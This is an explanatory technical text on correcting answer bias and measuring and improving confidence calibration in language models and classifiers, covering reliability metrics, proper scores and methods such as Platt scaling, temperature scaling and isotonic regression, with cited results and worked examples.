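Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether an offset can be measured once and reused. They took RBCorr's averages from one setting and applied them in another that differed only in the dataset, the model or the prompt format. Any new dataset had the same type of question, and any new model came from the same family. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of an offset measured in the new setting.

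Only 21.9% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and only 10.4% of transfers to another model or prompt format did. The 80% threshold is harsh, because on some datasets even the right offset barely changes accuracy, so whether a transfer reaches 80% of that change depends mostly on noise. But the averages over all transfers are also discouraging. Offsets from another dataset raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while offsets from another model or prompt format left it unchanged and slightly increased the bias.

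Even reordering the examples in a prompt can reverse a preference. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, replaced the usual labels on film reviews with unrelated words such as "cat" and "dog". One model they tested, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It answered "cat" 82% of the time when the labels of its eight examples alternated, but 17% of the time when the same examples were grouped by label. An offset that corrected the preference for "cat" in the first prompt would push answers to the second even further towards "dog".

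Evaluators therefore need to measure an offset again whenever the model, the prompt or the type of input changes. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest storing one for each prompt and question type, which is reasonable as long as the prompt stays fixed. Before reusing an offset in a new setting, evaluators can run a small balanced set of questions there and check whether the corrected answers are balanced too.

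### Batches that really are lopsided

Batch calibration treats a real imbalance in the answers as a bias. Suppose that 10% of cases are positive, and the model's average score is also 10% positive. For a case that the model scores 30% positive, the correction gives

$$\frac{0.30}{0.10} = 3, \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.90} = 0.78, \qquad \frac{3}{3 + 0.78} = 0.79$$

The correction raises the case's score from 30% to 79% positive. If the original 30% was accurate, 70 out of 100 such cases are negative, yet the correction labels all 100 positive. It lowers the cut-off on the original scores from 50% to 10%, so the answer changes for every case scored between those two values, usually from right to wrong.

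Applying only part of the correction doesn't necessarily fix this. At a strength of 0.75, the 30% case still comes out at 69%. The case counts as negative again only when the strength is below 0.39.

An evaluator can't detect the mistake from the average score alone, because a model that favours "negative" on balanced data can have the same 10% average as an unbiased model on data with few positives. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know the base rate.

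Zhang and colleagues warn that their batch correction lowers accuracy when the mix of answers is extreme. This probably happened in their largest test, which included 17,572 yes-no decisions. All the scores below use averaging over the order of the options.

| Further correction | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Batch average, strength 0.75 | 74.6% | 73.0% |
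| Batch average, full strength | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Neutral inputs, full strength | 60.7% | 58.2% |

Always giving each question's most common answer would score 73.6%, so the answers are quite lopsided. The full batch correction scored lower than that with both models. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the benefit depends on the task, but the lopsided answers are a likely cause of the low scores.

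Estimating the preference from neutral inputs made answers even worse, although this estimate doesn't depend on the mix of cases. Perhaps the models' preference on empty inputs was partly a sensible guess about which answer is usually right, or perhaps the inputs weren't neutral for these questions. On the multiple-choice questions in the same test, this method raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 67.7% to 68.6%.

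A sample of 100 labelled cases is enough to spot a serious imbalance. If 10% of all cases are positive, the sample will usually contain between 4 and 16 positives. RBCorr's balanced set should also avoid the problem, because its averages don't depend on how common each answer is in use. But at that 10% rate, finding 50 positives would mean labelling about 500 cases. Bhatt and Ivanova tested only on balanced data, where batch calibration did about as well as RBCorr without labels, so their results don't show how much the labels would help on imbalanced data.

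### Models with nothing beneath the preference

An offset moves every log-odds score by the same amount, so it can't change how the model ranks the cases. If the actual positives rank no higher than the actual negatives, no cut-off will separate them.

Guo and Yuan studied label collapse, their term for a model giving the same answer regardless of the input. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words. With eight alternating examples, all five models answered "circle" practically every time when the labels were "circle" and "square", but none collapsed when the labels were "strong" and "weak". Half of the 200 test inputs belonged to each class, so a collapsed model scored about 50%, the same as a model that guesses evenly.

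With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label pair in the correction test had collapsed. Batch calibration rebalanced all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the shifted scores contained no information about the input, so the models' answers were balanced but useless. On three new word pairs, the correction rebalanced all 298 collapsed cases, but accuracy reached 70% in only 207.

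This failure doesn't lower accuracy on balanced data, because the model was already at chance, but it can lower accuracy a lot on lopsided data. If 90% of cases are negative, a model that always answers "negative" is right 90% of the time, while one that guesses each answer half the time is right 50% of the time.

Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of the 45 collapsed combinations and unbalanced two of the 41 healthy ones. In the most severe cases, Guo and Yuan compared the log-odds on neutral inputs with the average log-odds on real ones. When the preference on neutral inputs was less than 55% as large as on real ones, the correction failed in all 18 attempts. When it was at least 80% as large, the correction worked in four out of five. An evaluator with roughly balanced inputs can make the same comparison before relying on "N/A" as a neutral input.

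The gap between the methods was wider with four labels than with two. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases, while contextual calibration repaired 49.

Batch calibration doesn't always restore balance. In *TriCalRAG*, it increased the number of lopsided combinations from 11 to 12, even though the data were balanced. A few extreme scores can produce this result. If nine cases have a log-odds of 1 and a tenth has −9, the average is 0, so the correction changes nothing and nine of the ten still count as positive.

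Guo and Yuan suggest a quick test for collapse that needs no labels. They flag a prompt if the average log-odds is above 3 or below −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for one answer. Of the prompts they flagged, 92.5% had collapsed, and the test caught 84.7% of all collapses. They tested only small models, so the threshold may not suit larger ones.

This test detects a strong preference, but it doesn't show whether the model's log-odds also distinguish positive cases from negative ones. To check that, an evaluator needs some labelled cases. They can compare each positive case with each negative case and count how often the positive one has the higher log-odds. A result near 50% means that no offset will help. An offset doesn't change the ranking, so they can run this check before correcting anything.

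In that situation, changing the prompt is a better option. In *TriCalRAG*, prompts with no examples were lopsided in five of eight combinations, and prompts with two fixed examples were lopsided in six. When each prompt included the three most similar past incidents and their outcomes, none of the eight was lopsided, even without correction. These examples give the model evidence about the case at hand, which a fixed offset does not.

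### What an evaluator gains when accuracy doesn't rise

Removing a preference can be useful even if the score stays the same, because it rules out one explanation for the model's mistakes. For example, scores on the science and engineering questions stayed flat after RBCorr was applied, so an evaluator can look for other causes, such as missing knowledge or a confusing prompt.

The correction also makes comparisons between models fairer. On bAbI, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% and the instruction-tuned version scored 86.6%. After RBCorr, they scored 87.9% and 88.7%. Nearly all of the original gap came from the base model's preference for one answer, which made it look much worse at reading than it was.

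The direction of the errors matters too when someone uses a model to estimate how common an answer is. Suppose half of the reviews in a set are positive and a model labels 80% of the set correctly. If all its mistakes are positive reviews labelled negative, it will label 30% of the set positive. If its mistakes go equally in both directions, it will label the correct 50% positive, although its accuracy is still 80%.

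## How is the match between confidence and accuracy measured?

Studies of bias correction mostly report accuracy and how often a model gives each answer. Both depend only on which answer has the highest probability, so they would be the same whether that probability was 51% or 99%. Checking whether the probabilities match the model's accuracy requires other measures.

### Three definitions

For a yes-no question, a model is calibrated if "yes" is true in a fraction p of the cases where it gives "yes" a probability of p:

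$$P(Y = \text{yes} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a definition that covers any number of options but looks only at the model's top answer. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, 80 of them should be right, whichever answers they are:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

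The strictest definition covers the whole distribution. Whenever the model states a particular set of probabilities, each option must be true as often as stated:

$$P(Y = i \mid \hat{\mathbf{p}} = \mathbf{p}) = p_i \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{p} \text{ and every option } i$$

A model that meets this definition also meets the top-answer one, but the reverse isn't true. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that always assigns 40%, 30% and 30% to three options whose true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The top answer is right 40% of the time, so the forecast meets the top-answer definition. But anyone acting on it would do better to choose the second option every time, since that option is right 50% of the time.

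Even with two options, a biased model can count as well calibrated under the top-answer definition. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 80% confidence in 100 cases and "no" with 80% confidence in another 100. If 90 of the "yes" answers and 70 of the "no" answers are right, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But "yes" is true in 90% of the cases where the model gave it a probability of 80%, and in 30% of the cases where the model gave it 20%. The model underestimates the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points in both groups, which shows up only under the yes-no definition.

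Whole-distribution calibration is hard to check because, with many options, the same set of probabilities rarely comes up twice. A common compromise is class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each option separately. It would catch both of the problems above, although the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that in rare cases a model can pass this test and fail the top-answer test.

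### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 65% of them right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so each group becomes a point. On the diagonal, accuracy equals confidence. The first point lies below the diagonal because the model is overconfident in that group, and the second lies slightly above it because the model is slightly underconfident.

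Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, weighting each group's gap between accuracy and confidence by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

Real models rarely produce exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers group answers into confidence bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here), for uses where the worst case matters most.

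ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or underconfident, and the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point is based on.

### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The same answer scores 0.105 if it is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both, but log loss has no upper limit, so a wrong answer at 99.99% confidence scores 9.2.

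Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Scoring by the absolute difference instead can reward overconfidence. With a true chance of 70%, the expected absolute difference is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest when the forecaster claims 100%.

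Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here ā is the overall share of right answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and a high value means the confidence levels separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

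In the 100-question example, overall accuracy is 74%, and the Brier score is 0.0070 (miscalibration) − 0.0054 (separation of the two groups) + 0.1924 (uncertainty) = 0.1940. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each part comes from comparing forecasts. Always stating 74% would score 0.1924, which is the uncertainty. Replacing 90% and 60% with the observed 80% and 65% would score 0.1870. The model's confidences do slightly worse than a constant 74% because miscalibration adds more to the score than separating the two groups subtracts.

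The split also quantifies Dawid's point about the forecaster who states the base rate every day. If it rains on 30% of days, that forecaster's ECE and reliability term are both 0, but the resolution is also 0, and the Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who says "100%" before every wet day and "0%" before every dry one has the same ECE but a Brier score of 0.

Zhu and Ebert, writing on forecast verification, point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. In the example, recalibration lowers the score to 0.1870, the lowest that relabelling the two groups can achieve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, including log loss.

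Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, used the constant forecast to test how researchers report results. They replaced every confidence from a 1,000-class image classifier with the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 separate images. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number. Accuracy was 85.1% in every row of their results table.

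| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| The same for every image | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The useless method easily wins on accuracy and ECE. Its log loss is high, mostly because it spreads the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes, but its Brier score is also poor. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or close variants, and recommend always adding a proper score.

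### What the bins do to ECE

Changing the bins can change ECE even if the model stays the same. If one wide bin held all 100 answers in the example, the overconfident and underconfident groups would partly cancel out. Average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 74%, so ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.04.

Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but they contain fewer answers, so chance has more influence. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, chance gaps add up instead of averaging out. With bins of 60 and 40 answers, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of a squared version of the binned estimate becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

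Modern classifiers often make the problem worse because most of their confidences are close to 100%. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that one or two crowded bins then determine most of the result. They ranked several correction methods, varying the number of bins from 10 to 50. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. Bins with equal numbers of predictions therefore give more stable rankings, but not stable enough to settle which method is best.

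The measured error also depends on how predictions are grouped. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, it cut ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they calculated the error separately for each class, the same correction cut it by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so the 78% figure overstates the improvement.

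Some remedies keep the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the ECE to allow for errors that the bins may hide. With bins 0.1 wide, an ECE of 0.08 would become 0.18, which is a very cautious figure.

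Other remedies drop the bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that predicts the correct probability from the stated one. The estimate of the average absolute gap is unbiased as long as this function correctly identifies whether each stated probability is too high or too low.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) addresses another fault of ECE, which can jump when a model's probabilities change only slightly. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 50% in every yes-no case, and half of the cases are "yes", so its ECE is 0. Now suppose it assigns 50.1% in the "yes" cases and 49.9% in the "no" cases. If a bin edge falls at 50%, ECE jumps to about 0.5, although each probability moved by only 0.1 percentage points.

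Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby predictions:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[K_\sigma(t, \hat{p})\,(y - \hat{p})\bigr] \Bigr|\, dt$$

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0), and K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when the prediction is close to t. The width σ controls how far the averaging reaches. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ that equals the resulting error, so users have nothing to tune. In the example with 50.1% and 49.9%, this gives about 0.02 instead of 0.5. In one of their examples, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies the measure to language models but fixes σ at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with older binned ones.

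### When lower ECE doesn't help users

Smoothing doesn't stop a constant forecast from getting a near-perfect result. Chidambaram and Ge's constant scored 0.002 on smooth ECE too.

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, found a similar weakness in a question-answering system that extracts answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Temperature scaling cut the system's ECE from 0.271 to 0.040 on the Natural Questions dataset. But on the harder HotpotQA dataset, every scaled confidence fell between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together. They had also chosen the temperature to minimise ECE, which made a low score more likely.

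They proposed a macro-averaged error, MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\text{average of } (1-\hat{p}) \text{ over right answers} + \text{average of } \hat{p} \text{ over wrong answers}\Bigr)$$

Giving every answer the same confidence always produces a MacroCE of exactly 0.5, so a system can no longer achieve a low error this way. On Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425. Across eight combinations of dataset and system, temperature scaling lowered ECE every time, but it made only small changes to MacroCE, lowering it in three cases and raising it in five.

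MacroCE uses absolute differences, so it isn't a proper score. In the 100-question example, perfect recalibration to 80% and 65% worsens it from 0.472 to 0.486. Claiming 100% confidence for the first group and 0% for the second improves it to 0.406, even though 65% of the second group's answers are right. MacroCE mainly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so temperature scaling's poor result doesn't mean that its probabilities were wrong. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for middling confidence.

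They also asked 20 people to judge whether the system's answers were right, with five people in each of four conditions. Their judgements' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48 with the raw confidences and 0.54 with the temperature-scaled ones. It was 0.58 with a third kind of confidence, which was always 0 or 1 depending on whether versions of the model saved during training agreed. MacroCE ranked the three kinds of confidence in the same order as the F1 scores, but ECE didn't. Temperature scaling seems to have helped people more than its small change in MacroCE suggests, though the groups were small.

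### Which answer counts as correct

All these measures need a correct answer for each case, but people sometimes disagree about what it is. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say one sentence implies another and 40 say it doesn't. If the dataset records only the majority view, a model that assigns "implies" a probability of 60% on many such pairs is right every time and looks badly underconfident, even though its 60% exactly matches the share of people who chose that answer.

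In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each sentence pair, and on images with about 51 judgements each. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the spread of human answers, then compared the two on new cases. The table shows the results for DistilBERT, a small language model, on one part of ChaosNLI.

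| Temperature fitted to | ECE against majority labels | Brier score against human spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority labels | 0.091 | 0.184 |
| Human spread | 0.130 | 0.140 |

Each temperature scores better on the target it was fitted to, so which one is better depends on what counts as correct. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to majority labels had a worse Brier score against the spread of human labels than the temperature fitted to that spread. The average difference was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images, where people disagreed less.

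The language figure probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, but fitted the human-spread temperature on half of the ChaosNLI cases, which are unusually ambiguous. In five of the six language combinations, the human-spread temperature also had the lower ECE against majority labels. Much of the gap may exist because that temperature was fitted on cases similar to the test cases. DistilBERT's result in the table is the clearest evidence that the fitting target itself matters.

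A model's probabilities should match the majority labels if they are used to predict how a panel will vote, but the spread of readers' labels if they are used to predict what one randomly chosen reader will say.

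## How do Platt scaling, temperature scaling and related methods correct confidence?

Confidence calibration usually leaves the model unchanged. A user collects cases with known answers and fits a function that turns the model's scores into better probabilities. The cases must be new to the model. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier does better on its training data than on new data, so a correction fitted to training data would leave the probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

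### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers that give each case a raw score instead of a probability. The sign of the score decides the answer. Platt's solution was to pass the score f through a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(af + b)}}$$

On the log-odds scale this is the straight line af + b, with slope a and offset b.

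A straight line is exactly right under one assumption, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, spell out. Suppose that the scores of the positive cases and those of the negative cases each follow a bell curve, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same variance σ². The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at score f is

$$\frac{(f-\mu_-)^2 - (f-\mu_+)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma^2}\left(f - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}\right)$$

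The f² terms cancel, leaving a linear function of f. Adding the log-odds of the base rate gives the log-odds that the case is positive. The slope depends on how well the scores separate the two classes, and the offset depends on where the scores are centred and how common positives are. If one bell curve is wider than the other, an f² term remains and a linear function is only an approximation.

To find a and b, Platt minimised log loss on the labelled cases, but with targets slightly inside 0 and 1. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, the targets are

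$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the smoothed targets are 0.917 and 0.011. The smoothing matters most when every positive case scores higher than every negative one. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper slope would then always lower the log loss, and the fitted probabilities would move towards 0% and 100%.

*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, proved that this is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which used the last case's target to calculate every case's loss. Even with the bug fixed, the code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two datasets, while their own version produced none.

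### What the offset guarantees

At the lowest point of the log loss, a tiny change in the offset makes no difference. This condition has a simple meaning. For one case with log-odds x, probability p and target t, the slope of the log loss is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[-t\ln p - (1-t)\ln(1-p)\bigr] = -t(1-p) + (1-t)p = p - t$$

because dp/dx = p(1−p). Raising the offset by a small amount raises every case's log-odds by that amount, so the differences must add up to zero over all n cases:

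$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - t_i) = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i$$

The mean prediction equals the mean target, which is the observed frequency when the targets are 0 and 1. Platt's smoothed targets shift it slightly, for example from 10% to 10.1% when 10 of 100 cases are positive.

The slope adds a second condition:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,(p_i - t_i) = 0$$

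Together, the two conditions mean that the errors average zero and have no linear trend as the score rises. They don't rule out errors that cancel, such as predictions too high at both ends of the scale and too low in the middle. They also hold only for the cases used in the fit.

Two numbers are enough to correct the previous section's example of 100 answers, in which 80% of the 60 answers given with 90% confidence were right, and 65% of the 40 given with 60% confidence. Let f be the log-odds of the stated confidence, which is 2.197 for the first group and 0.405 for the second, and let "positive" mean that the answer is right. With plain targets, the fit gives a slope of 0.428 and an offset of 0.446:

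$$0.428 \times 2.197 + 0.446 = 1.386, \qquad 0.428 \times 0.405 + 0.446 = 0.619$$

These are the log-odds of 80% and 65%, so the confidence for both groups is now correct. A line can pass through any two points, but it usually can't fit three or more groups exactly. The offset in this example raises confidence in whichever answer the model chose, so it doesn't favour one answer over another.

### Temperature scaling

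Platt's method handles two answers. For models with any number of answers, Guo and colleagues dropped the offset and kept a single number, the temperature T, which divides every score before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the scores never changes, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

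When a question has two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. At T = 1.585, a confidence of 90% becomes 80%, because 2.197/1.585 = 1.386. A confidence of 60% becomes 56%, because 0.405/1.585 = 0.256. In the 100-answer example, this corrects the confidence of the first group but worsens that of the second, which was already underconfident.

| | Stated | Right | T = 1.585 | T = 1.51 | Platt scaling |
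| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, 60 answers | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Confidence, 40 answers | 60% | 65% | 56% | 57% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.08 | | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0 |

ECE still falls by more than half because the first group is larger and had the wider gap. No single temperature could fix both groups, because temperatures above 1 lower every confidence above 50% and temperatures below 1 raise them all.

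Minimising log loss would give T = 1.51. Only the slope condition applies, so each group's error counts in proportion to the group's size times its log-odds. This weight is 60 × 2.197 = 132 for the first group and 40 × 0.405 = 16 for the second, so the confident answers dominate the fit. Without an offset, mean confidence also need not equal accuracy. At T = 1.51, mean confidence is 71%, although 74% of the answers are right.

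A single temperature fully corrects a model that overstates all its evidence by the same factor. Kull and colleagues give the example of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every piece of evidence as independent. If it receives two copies of the same evidence, each implying a probability of 80%, it counts both and outputs 94%. Its log-odds are exactly twice the correct value, so T = 2 restores the 80%.

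Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, are often underconfident. If the right probability is 0, noise in a few trees can only push the average up, because no tree can go below 0. The reverse happens near 1. According to scikit-learn's documentation, such models rarely give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they need a temperature below 1.

### One offset for each answer

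A model with many answers may be overconfident and also give some answers too much probability on average. Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested as well, has a separate slope and offset for each answer:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j z_j + b_j}}$$

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proposed a version between the two, bias-corrected temperature scaling. It has one temperature for all answers and an offset for each:

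$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

With two answers, only the difference between the offsets matters, so this is the same as Platt scaling.

They developed it for classifiers that have to cope with changing base rates, but it also fixes a fault that appears when nothing has changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the average predicted probability of each class with its true share. The test photographs came from the same source as those used for the fit. After temperature scaling, the averages were still noticeably off. Both methods with offsets brought them significantly closer. The reason is the fitting condition from Platt scaling, which now holds for every answer separately:

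$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} p_i(x_m) = \text{share of cases in which answer } i \text{ is true}$$

The fitted offsets pull each class's average predicted probability towards that class's share of the data, whereas the offsets used in bias correction aim to make the averages equal.

Offsets can change the top answer. If a model gives two answers 55% and 45%, lowering the first answer's score by 0.3 reduces its probability to 47.5%. Accuracy may therefore rise or fall, which can't happen with a temperature alone.

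### Steps and bent curves

All these methods fit a straight line on the log-odds scale, or one for each answer. When the true relation between score and probability is curved on that scale, a more flexible function may fit better.

Histogram binning replaces each probability with the outcome frequency observed in its bin. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between scores and true frequencies, but each bin needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. If the true frequency is 80% and the bin holds 50 cases, the observed frequency has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Chance can also give a bin with higher scores a lower probability than a bin with lower scores.

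Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. It fits the step function that has the smallest squared error without ever decreasing, and the data determine where the steps fall. The usual procedure sorts the outcomes by score and averages neighbours wherever a higher value comes before a lower one. Suppose five cases, from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes no, yes, no, yes and yes. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both become 50%, and the five probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

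The example also shows the weakness of isotonic regression, since a new case with a high score would get 100% on the evidence of two cases. According to scikit-learn's guide, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 labelled cases, but can overfit with fewer.

Scaling-binning first fits a curve such as Platt's, then divides the curve's outputs into bins and replaces each output with the average output in its bin. This average is much less noisy than an observed frequency, because the outputs in a bin are all similar, while outcomes are either 0 or 1. The curve's shape still limits how well the result can fit. The main benefit is that the corrected model outputs only a few different probabilities, so a user can check each one against new outcomes.

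Beta calibration keeps a smooth curve but lets it bend differently at the two ends. For a stated probability s, it gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c$$

The first term dominates when s is near 0, and the second dominates when s is near 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a stated 99% falls to 91%, while a stated 1% stays at 1%. This suits a model that is overconfident about only one of the answers. When a equals b, the formula is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of s.

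Kull and colleagues designed beta calibration partly because people often apply Platt's curve to the probability s itself. No logistic curve of s is the line p = s, so this version makes an already calibrated model worse. Beta calibration leaves the probabilities unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. In one of their examples, with the classifier AdaBoost, Platt's curve made the probabilities worse, while beta calibration barely changed them. Across 41 datasets, they found that beta calibration worked better than Platt's curve for AdaBoost and naive Bayes. Applying Platt scaling to the log-odds of s can also leave a calibrated model unchanged, and it has one fewer parameter to fit than beta calibration.

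The table compares the methods for a model with K possible answers. The last column describes what happens when there are only two possible answers and a user sorts the cases by their probability of "yes".

| Method | Numbers to fit | Labelled cases needed | Can the top answer change? | Order of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Fewest | No | Kept |
| Platt scaling (K = 2) | 2 | Few | Yes | Kept |
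| Beta calibration (K = 2) | 3 | Few | Yes | Kept |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | K + 1 | More as K grows | Yes | Kept |
| Vector scaling | 2K | More as K grows | Yes | Can change |
| Scaling-binning | The curve's, plus one per bin | Fewer than histogram binning | Yes | Ties |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Enough to fill every bin | Yes | Ties and reversals |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | About 1,000 or more | Yes | Ties |

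Ties matter to a user who wants to review the least certain cases first, because tied cases have no order. With three or more answers, even temperature scaling can change which cases look most certain. Suppose a model assigns 60%, 20% and 20% to the answers to one question, and 55%, 45% and almost 0% to the answers to another. At T = 2, the top answers have 46% and about 52%, so the second question now has the more confident answer, although the top answer to each question is unchanged.

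### The 2017 comparison

Temperature scaling became the standard method after a large test by Guo and colleagues. At the time, many researchers thought neural networks didn't need such correction. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, had found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities, unlike naive Bayes.

By 2017 networks were much larger. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165. Guo and colleagues suggest that a large network first learns to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. It can then still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new examples doesn't match the extra confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test photographs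 fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose.

They then compared the correction methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset, drawn from six image datasets and four text datasets. Every method used a separate validation set from the same source as the test data. For isotonic regression and histogram binning, they fitted a separate function for each class and rescaled the results to add up to one. They also tried matrix scaling, in which each corrected score can depend on the scores of all the classes. The table gives ECE with 15 bins for five of the combinations.

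| Data | Classes | Validation cases | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
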